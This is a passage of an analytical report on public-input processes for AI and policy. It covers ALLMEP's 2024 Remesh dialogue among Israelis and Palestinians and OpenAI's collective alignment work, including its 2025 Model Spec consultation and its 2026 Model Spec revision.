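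The team counted three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either of the other groups.

### Who took part

ALLMEP sent invitations to its member organizations, and its leaders personally contacted the heads of some of them. Each side first had its own session. The paper estimates that at least 70 Israeli Jews, 28 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 13 Palestinian citizens of Israel took part in these sessions, and 138 people in the joint phase that followed.

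The exact numbers are unknown because participants were anonymous and the team couldn't track them between stages. An earlier version of the paper puts the joint phase at about 120 people. ALLMEP's project summary for the Paris Peace Forum, *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025), gives 420 peacebuilders, which is more than the sum of the paper's four estimates. That figure may count some people several times.

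### Separate sessions before a joint one

The organizers held separate sessions to build enough trust for a joint one. The first group had to take part without seeing reassuring results from the others, and the organizers chose Israeli Jews to go first because of the imbalance of power.

Participants described their values, their hopes for the future and their *red lines*, acts or words that could end the dialogue. They named red lines they wouldn't cross themselves and ones they wouldn't accept the other side crossing. The authors then took the top three red lines that Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza set for each other, and paired them with red lines the other side had set for itself. For example, Palestinians wouldn't accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said that talk of deporting Palestinians crossed a red line.

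Other pairs match less closely. Palestinians objected to support for the war on Gaza and to the view that the Israeli army is moral, and the paired Israeli red line was harming Palestinian civilians. An Israeli could accept that limit and still support the war. According to the paper, the pairs shouldn't be treated as equivalent.

One Israeli red line was justifying the attack of October 7, 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the results, there was strong concern that this red line would rule out any discussion of why the attack had happened. The group settled on a distinction between justifying the attack (claiming it was morally right) and explaining its causes. This was probably the most useful clarification of the separate phase, and it came from people talking to each other, which participants can't do on Remesh.

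### Choosing the answers

As in 2023, the team looked for answers with high agreement in their least favorable demographic group. It also added a second test, based on the method that X uses to choose which Community Notes to show. This method models each vote, coded as 1 for agree and −1 for disagree, as

vote ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, i_p is one person's tendency to agree with anything, and i_s is the statement's appeal across sides. The numbers f_p and f_s place the person and the statement on the main line of disagreement, which the software finds in the votes. If both lean the same way, their product is positive and agreement is more likely.

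The team selected statements with a slant f_s near 0 and an appeal i_s near 2, using the distance

d = √(f_s² + (i_s − 2)²)

Suppose one statement has an appeal of 1.2 and a slant of 0.9, and another has an appeal of 1.0 and a slant of 0.1. Their distances are about 1.20 and 1.00, so the second ranks higher despite its lower appeal.

This test identifies sides from how people voted, so it can detect a divide that no demographic question covers. But the team kept every statement that passed either test, so a statement that one side of such a divide rejected could still qualify if it had enough agreement across demographic groups.

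### Drafting in three languages

A GPT-4 model listed the distinct ideas in the selected answers, then wrote each as a short statement, keeping the participants' own words where possible. Language experts compared the drafts with the original answers, and reviewers from every side had to agree that the final versions were fair.

The prompts for the separate sessions included sample statements to show the style. One sample, in both Hebrew and Arabic, described lasting peace and security in the region. According to ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024), the most desired outcome in those sessions was "ending the war and achieving peace and regional stability", with support from 97% of Israeli Jews and 100% of both Palestinian groups. The sample gave the model a version of this answer in advance, though peacebuilders would surely have asked for peace anyway. The joint phase avoided this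 problem because its published prompts show the format with placeholder text only.

For the separate sessions, the team ran small blind tests in which native speakers compared statements from different versions of the prompts. The speakers always preferred the output of prompts written entirely in their own language. In the joint session, Google Translate put each answer into Hebrew, Arabic and English while people were voting. The organizers told participants about the machine translation and asked them to write clearly, but nobody could check the translations as they appeared.

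Native speakers checked the final statements, a sensible precaution with language models. Wählisch and Kufus cite research in which GPT-3.5's casualty figures for Israeli airstrikes were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic.

Even so, the final Arabic and Hebrew versions differ slightly, so the two sides didn't approve exactly the same text. In one statement, everyone must "demand" an end to the occupation in the Arabic version but "call for" it in the Hebrew. Another condemns violence in Arabic but rejects every form of violence in Hebrew. These differences may only reflect what sounds natural in each language.

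### What the sides supported

Participants rated each statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and also ranked the statements in each set. The table gives the share of participants who agreed or strongly agreed, taken from the side where it was lowest, and a score based on the rankings. First place earns one point, second place half a point, third place a third of a point, and so on. The authors averaged the scores within each side and then across the three sides, so each side counted equally regardless of its size.

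| Statement, in summary | Lowest agreement on any side | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | | |
| An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 |
| An international fund to build foundations for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 |
| A global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 90% | 0.31 |
| A place for civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 |
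| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 93% | 0.27 |
| **To residents of the region** | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 92% | 0.49 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 84% | 0.47 |
| Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 0.43 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 |

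The ceasefire demand was the clear priority. Anyone who didn't rank it first gave it at most half a point, so its score of 0.88 means at least 76% ranked it first, averaged across the sides. It also combines two demands, so it has some of the trade-offs that the 2023 process lacked. But it leaves open how long the ceasefire should last and what Israel would give in return for the hostages.

Which demand ranks second depends on how the votes are counted. Recognition of trauma comes last by points but second in an instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the demand with the fewest first choices. The four demands other than the ceasefire shared at most 24% of first choices, so a few people could decide which came second. ALLMEP reports that Jewish Israelis emphasized relationships and trauma more, while Palestinians emphasized justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. Recognition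 of trauma may therefore have drawn its first choices mostly from one side.

Readers can't confirm this from the published results, or see which side was less enthusiastic about any statement. The authors did not publish each side's figures for the joint vote, in case someone used them to stir up division.

The final paper gives 84% for the statement about pressing governments and 92% for the one about occupation, but the earlier version has these figures the other way around, so it is uncertain which is right. If the earlier version is correct, the demand to end the occupation was the most divisive of the ten statements, which would fit the differences that ALLMEP describes.

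### Compared with the 2023 runs

| Step | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Paid sample balanced to match the US population | Peacebuilders invited through their organizations |
| Groups in the final vote | 19 overlapping segments | Three separate sides |
| Link between draft and answers | GPT-4 matches each clause to an answer and scores the support | Language experts compare statements with the answers |
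| Revision | Experts, then comments from a second public sample | Experts and reviewers from every side |
| Final vote | About 900 people per run, on each clause and the whole set | About 138 people, on each statement, with a ranking |
| Product | 11 to 15 rules for an AI assistant | Five demands to leaders and five messages to residents |

Oversight improved the most. In 2023 the facilitators chose the questions and edited the drafts largely on their own authority. In 2024 representatives of each side, who had a strong interest in noticing any bias from the facilitators, reviewed the questions, the draft statements and the calculated results before the project moved on.

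The ranking was another improvement because it showed which of several acceptable demands people cared about most. The organizers were also more open about AI. Their invitations mentioned an AI-based tool, and they held calls where anyone with doubts could ask how it worked. In at least one 2023 session, by contrast, the description that participants read before rating the process didn't mention GPT-4.

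In 2023 Konya and colleagues could show each drafted clause beside its score and supporting answer, so others could check it. The experts' comparison in 2024 may well have been more careful than GPT-4's, but the paper includes no similar record for the ten statements, which makes them harder for outsiders to trace to evidence.

Participants also lost the chance to revise the text, because only reviewers could change the draft. Everyone else could only vote and rank. The authors list as future work a process in which people critique and refine drafts.

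Participants had voted to include civil society in "peacebuilding discussions", but a joint letter to world leaders calls for including it in "all peacebuilding and diplomatic discussions", which would cover formal talks between governments. Many participants might have welcomed the stronger wording, but they didn't vote on it.

Some participants said the live sessions moved too fast for them to think, much like the complaint from Yemen in 2020. They also said they needed to speak to each other and see each other's faces. Others valued the anonymity because it let them write without fear of judgment. Wählisch and Kufus argue that building trust is the main purpose of many peace dialogues and that technology can't meaningfully speed it up.

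### What happened to the demands

ALLMEP planned to take the five demands to governments and to use the messages to residents in its members' campaigns. It has since run larger exercises on Remesh under the name AI Pulse. ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* page describes a dialogue and follow-up poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders in June 2025. According to ALLMEP's *Amidst Regional Escalation, Civil Society Took Center Stage in Paris*, that work contributed to a Call to Action, which the network delivered to France's foreign minister and President Emmanuel Macron. A text informed by the method had therefore reached senior politicians within a year, though it was newer than the 2024 letter.

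One of the five demands has been partly met. In June 2026 Britain, Australia and Canada each put £1 million into a new peacebuilding fund, according to the British foreign ministry (FCDO) notice *UK, Australia and Canada launch peacebuilding fund for Israel and Palestine* (2026). The fund wasn't yet operating then. That September, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders briefing the UN Security Council asked more governments to join it, according to ALLMEP's *At UN Security Council, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders call on governments* (2026).

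The 2024 vote deserves little credit for the fund, because ALLMEP had campaigned for one since 2009, according to its press release *G7 Leaders Confront Middle East Crisis with Joint Israeli-Palestinian Proposals in Hand* (PR Newswire, 2026). The release also mentions the ceasefire and return of hostages in 2025. France's foreign minister gave civil society some credit for the diplomacy that preceded them, but nothing in these accounts connects the ceasefire or the hostages' return to the 2024 letter.

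### Agreement among people who already want peace

The conditions were much harder than in 2023. People took part during a war, in three languages, with strong reasons to distrust each other. According to the paper, many had doubted that a constructive joint dialogue was possible. The joint session went ahead, and every side endorsed statements that included an end to the occupation and self-determination for both peoples. This is good evidence that the format can work among people in conflict who are willing to use it.

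The result is weaker evidence that the method creates agreement or uncovers hidden agreement. The participants worked for organizations in a network devoted to Israeli–Palestinian peace, so the people most opposed to a ceasefire or a Palestinian state were probably absent. Two of the five demands also served the participants' own organizations, so it isn't surprising that at least 94% of civil society workers on every side wanted a place for civil society in peace discussions, or that 93% wanted a fund that might support their work.

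The paper compares its 84–96% support with that for recommendations from citizens' assemblies, which usually get 60–95% overall. But assembly members are chosen randomly, so they include people who dislike the whole idea under discussion. As in 2023, the vote also lacked an alternative for comparison, such as a list of demands written by ALLMEP's staff without Remesh or GPT-4.

The published statements may also be the easiest to agree on. The paper covers only two of the topics from the joint phase and reports selected results that were meant for outside use. ALLMEP's summary includes a question that divided participants, with 53% wanting to prioritize public pressure on leaders and 42% wanting to build public support first. The paper acknowledges that ranking statements by agreement may favor bland or abstract ones, which are harder to turn into a peace agreement.

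A stronger test would include people who don't already support peacebuilding. ALLMEP began surveying the general public in 2025, and said in its 2026 press release that large majorities of Israelis and Palestinians accept or support a regional framework with a Palestinian state beside Israel. These were opinion surveys, and the network still describes cross-border dialogue among the public as an aspiration. As a step toward it, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues suggest that a varied group could write the statements online, and representative samples, including people in refugee camps and rural areas, could then vote on them by phone or in person. Supporters of the war could then vote too, and some of the ten statements might not pass.

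## What OpenAI did with the public's input

In January 2024, when OpenAI reported on the grant program, it said a new Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers would build a system for collecting the public's views on model behavior and encoding them into its models. The team would also run pilots to bring the ten grant teams' prototypes into the way OpenAI steers its models. Both promises were about methods, and OpenAI never promised to adopt the rules that the grant teams produced.

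### What became of the team and the pilots

Three months later, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the new team, gave a talk recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). He said the team was already incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into OpenAI's development and deployment processes, but he didn't name them in his presentation. He praised the Remesh project for showing how support for each part of a policy varied across subgroups. But when he described the system for encoding public input, he singled out the ideas of the Case Law team, which had experts judge sample requests and then built rules from their judgments.

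The work continued with pilot studies, reported in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. A consultation of about the same size followed in August 2025, and a public dataset in January 2026. Tyna Eloundou, who had announced the team with Lee, worked on both. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in. By then OpenAI described it as a research effort or a mechanism, so it isn't clear whether a separate team still existed.

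None of these accounts shows that OpenAI adopted the guidelines on medical advice, wars or vaccines, or that it applied the Remesh process to its own rules. OpenAI may have used ideas from the project without announcing it, but there is no documented case of this.

### The 2025 consultation on the Model Spec

The clearest record of OpenAI using public input in its rules concerns the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

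Each participant reviewed between five and 20 invented requests, without reading the Model Spec. The requests covered subjects where people could reasonably disagree about the best response. For each one, participants ranked four possible answers and gave their reasons. They also rated six criteria that an answer might meet, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

To find out where the public disagreed with the Spec, the researchers had GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, rank the same four answers according to the Spec's text. They called this system the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

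The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the document, so the model might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the Spec. Comparing the model's rankings with and without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the text.

The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and reran the ranker to see whether agreement improved. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred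 that participants would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. But this approach requires a person to read the responses, so it would be hard to extend to many more participants.

The proposals then went to internal review, where OpenAI weighed them against its safety policy, product plans and risks that participants hadn't considered. The summary in OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), from a company that sells AI consulting, describes three of the outcomes:

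| Subject | What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Accepted: the rule now applies whatever the topic, politician or party, with the existing ban on manipulative targeting |
| Political content tailored to individuals | More of it, according to many participants | Refused, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting |
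| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission, according to a large share | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work on safeguards |

The public did not change OpenAI's mind about a principle in any of these three cases. The accepted change clarified a rule that already allowed persuasive political content. The deferred change matched a position OpenAI said it already intended to take, and the refused one would have gone against its existing policy. OpenAI accepted other changes, and some may have gone further. But the company said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the most authority.

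### Judging answers or writing rules

The consultation and the Remesh process put the public at opposite ends of the work.

| | Remesh process, 2023 | Model Spec consultation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 4,700 in the United States | About 1,000 in 19 countries |
| What they received | Teaching material and open questions | Sample requests with four answers each |
| What they contributed | Proposed rules, and votes on one another's proposals | Rankings, reasons and criteria |
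| Who turned this into rules | GPT-4, facilitators and experts | AI models and OpenAI researchers |
| Who approved the final text | About 900 voters in each run | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Documented effect on OpenAI's rules | None | Several changes to the Model Spec |

Ranking concrete answers shows which responses people want. This avoids a problem that affected all three sets of guidelines in 2023, when voters could approve of a vague rule while imagining different applications of it.

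The weakness is that someone other than the participant has to infer the rule. A participant who dislikes one tailored campaign message may object to the tailoring, the tone or the candidate. OpenAI didn't show participants its final proposals, and it concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant. On Remesh, the last group of voters read the text that the team published. Their approval had more influence within that process, but the process had no power over how ChatGPT behaved.

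Participants in the 2025 consultation also had less influence on one another than those on Remesh, where a rule that one person typed could win votes from the rest of the group. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same data on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reports that nobody else saw or rated the criteria a participant added. Each request had ratings from an average of about 17 people. That would be far too few to compare demographic groups on a single request, even if participants had not been spread across 19 countries, so there was little scope for the kind of bridging the Remesh team attempted.

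The topics overlapped only in part. Hitzig and colleagues list the twelve parts of the Model Spec that they used to generate requests, including the rules on erotica and gore and on targeted political manipulation. Medical advice isn't on the list by name, although the broad heading "Stay in bounds" could cover it. The consultation therefore wasn't designed to test the rule that most resembles the 2023 medical guidelines.

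After removing unusable material, the researchers published 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another, while the core version keeps about four compatible, highly rated criteria per request. One request concerned the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants on balance favored a criterion that the answer should stick to those advantages, without moral commentary unless the user asked for it. They also favored one that it should assess the effects on gender equality. The core version includes only the second of these criteria. The researchers warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants, much as selection by popularity can on Remesh.

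In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that better met the crowd's criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the criteria predicted the order of about three in four pairs. That is a useful result because the new answers were all versions of one that people already liked and may have differed only slightly. The higher accuracy for combined rankings also suggests that such criteria describe a crowd better than they describe any one person in it.

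Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a way to study disagreement and diagnose how models behave. They stress that the criteria express participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that a higher score isn't always better because participants' wishes may conflict with principles such as safety. The dataset makes public input measurable, but it isn't yet the system OpenAI promised in 2024 for encoding that input into models.

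### The 2023 clauses and the October 2026 Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency, and show care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same ranking of instructions by authority.

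The most popular clause in the 2023 medical guidelines requires an assistant to always make clear that it isn't a qualified medical professional. The closest of the five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A model could satisfy that value without a standard disclaimer that it isn't a doctor, for example by explaining why nobody can identify the cause of chest pain from a typed message.

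In the tests by Flathers and colleagues, OpenAI's newer models rarely added one. But the models' behavior is an imperfect guide to the company's intentions. OpenAI says that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec," according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

The clause that rules out diagnosis and treatment advice has a closer match in the Model Spec of February 2025, which had a rule titled "Provide information without giving regulated advice." Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it among the rules that developers could override, so a company building a product for hospitals could have relaxed it. The 2023 clause makes no exceptions. Since the 2026 revision changed little in practice, a similar rule probably still applies.

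The five values alone don't determine whether the assistant should name the most likely cause of the pain. Human agency is a reason to tell the user, because people choose better when they know more. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and substitutes its own judgment. But care includes following professional norms, and a doctor would hesitate to diagnose chest pain without an examination. The 2023 clause settles this by forbidding a diagnosis. Worked examples could settle it for the Spec, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

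All three sets of guidelines include a clause on regular updates, which matches OpenAI's practice almost exactly. OpenAI calls the Model Spec an evolving document and has revised it repeatedly since the first version in 2024.

None of these similarities shows that the Remesh participants influenced OpenAI. Almost any technology company would update its rules as its products changed, whether or not the public asked, and licensing laws and the fear of lawsuits could explain why it would avoid giving medical advice. In 2025, after rumors that ChatGPT had stopped discussing health, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported that OpenAI's usage policy already had a line about advice that "requires a license," and that older policies had included similar warnings.

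The first Model Spec came out after the Remesh sessions, so the sessions may have influenced it, but OpenAI could also have reached the same positions independently. Better evidence of influence would be an entry in the Spec's public changelog that credited the dialogues, or a draft that changed after OpenAI's staff read the guidelines. For the 2025 consultation, OpenAI published this kind of evidence on political content, including the old wording, the new wording and the public input that prompted the change.

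### Whether public input should bind the company

In his 2024 talk, Lee gave several reasons for seeking public input. He didn't think one could trust "any single small group of people" to always choose well for the rest of humanity. He also expected input to increase trust, bring in more varied ideas, and make models more useful in other cultures, which would help OpenAI sell them. And if models behaved as people wanted, legislators might have less reason to take severe action against the company.

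Only the argument about small groups requires the public to have any power. Good market research could achieve most of what the other arguments call for. Lee explained why power matters when he distinguished between democratizing the use of AI and democratizing its governance. A free version of a chatbot gives more people access, he said, but whoever governs the company can withdraw it. Whoever governs a company can also end public consultations that it holds voluntarily.

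Perrigo wrote in TIME that competition in the industry made it uncertain how binding public input would be. In a note on the story, he asked what would happen if the incentives of capital conflicted with the will of the people. Suppose OpenAI had committed to the 2023 medical guidelines and users found the constant disclaimers tiresome. A rival that left them out could attract those users, and OpenAI's managers would face pressure to abandon the commitment. A law covering every company would remove that disadvantage, but a company can't enact one.

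OpenAI has described the public's role in different ways. Altman had spoken to Perrigo of "mass-scale direct democracy." In April 2026, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role*, the company committed to keeping decisions about AI subject to "democratic processes" rather than leaving them to AI labs alone. Six months later, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI said that it writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions. The last two statements are compatible if "democratic processes" means legislation, but harder to reconcile if it means that the public should help write the rules for ChatGPT.

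There is a reasonable case for letting OpenAI refuse proposals. Participants in 2025 considered one request at a time, and a single campaign message tailored to one voter may look harmless even though sending millions of them is dangerous. Revel and Pénigaud would also object to treating the results as more than a compass. But OpenAI could also refuse proposals for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't attend its internal reviews. It could keep its veto and still commit in advance to publishing every proposal, the level of support for it and the reason for any refusal.

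In *Who is the public?* (2026), Jessica Dai, who organized a conference on public feedback for AI at UC Berkeley in August 2026, proposes more modestly that evaluations and other aggregated information can influence important decisions, even though decision makers don't usually listen to the public. What this information can influence depends partly on whose views it includes. Records of real conversations show how people use AI, but not why or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask about both in studies, but they usually pay participants up to $10 an hour (the Remesh team paid somewhat more), and Dai questions whether people who accept that pay represent anyone else.

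She suggests trusting poll results to no more than one significant figure and using them for broad judgments of the public's mood. At that precision, all three sets of guidelines had the same support, about 80%. OpenAI could still learn from such a result that most participants accepted limits on medical advice, but couldn't use it to settle the wording of a rule.

Public input may also influence the company from outside. Dai says national polls helped prompt the journalist Jasmine Sun to report on opposition to new data centers. The polls showed that these were about as unpopular as nuclear and coal plants, or more so, but people in San Francisco's technology industry had tended to dismiss the opposition as misinformation. The polls drew attention to a disagreement the industry was underestimating, without anyone having to accept them as binding.
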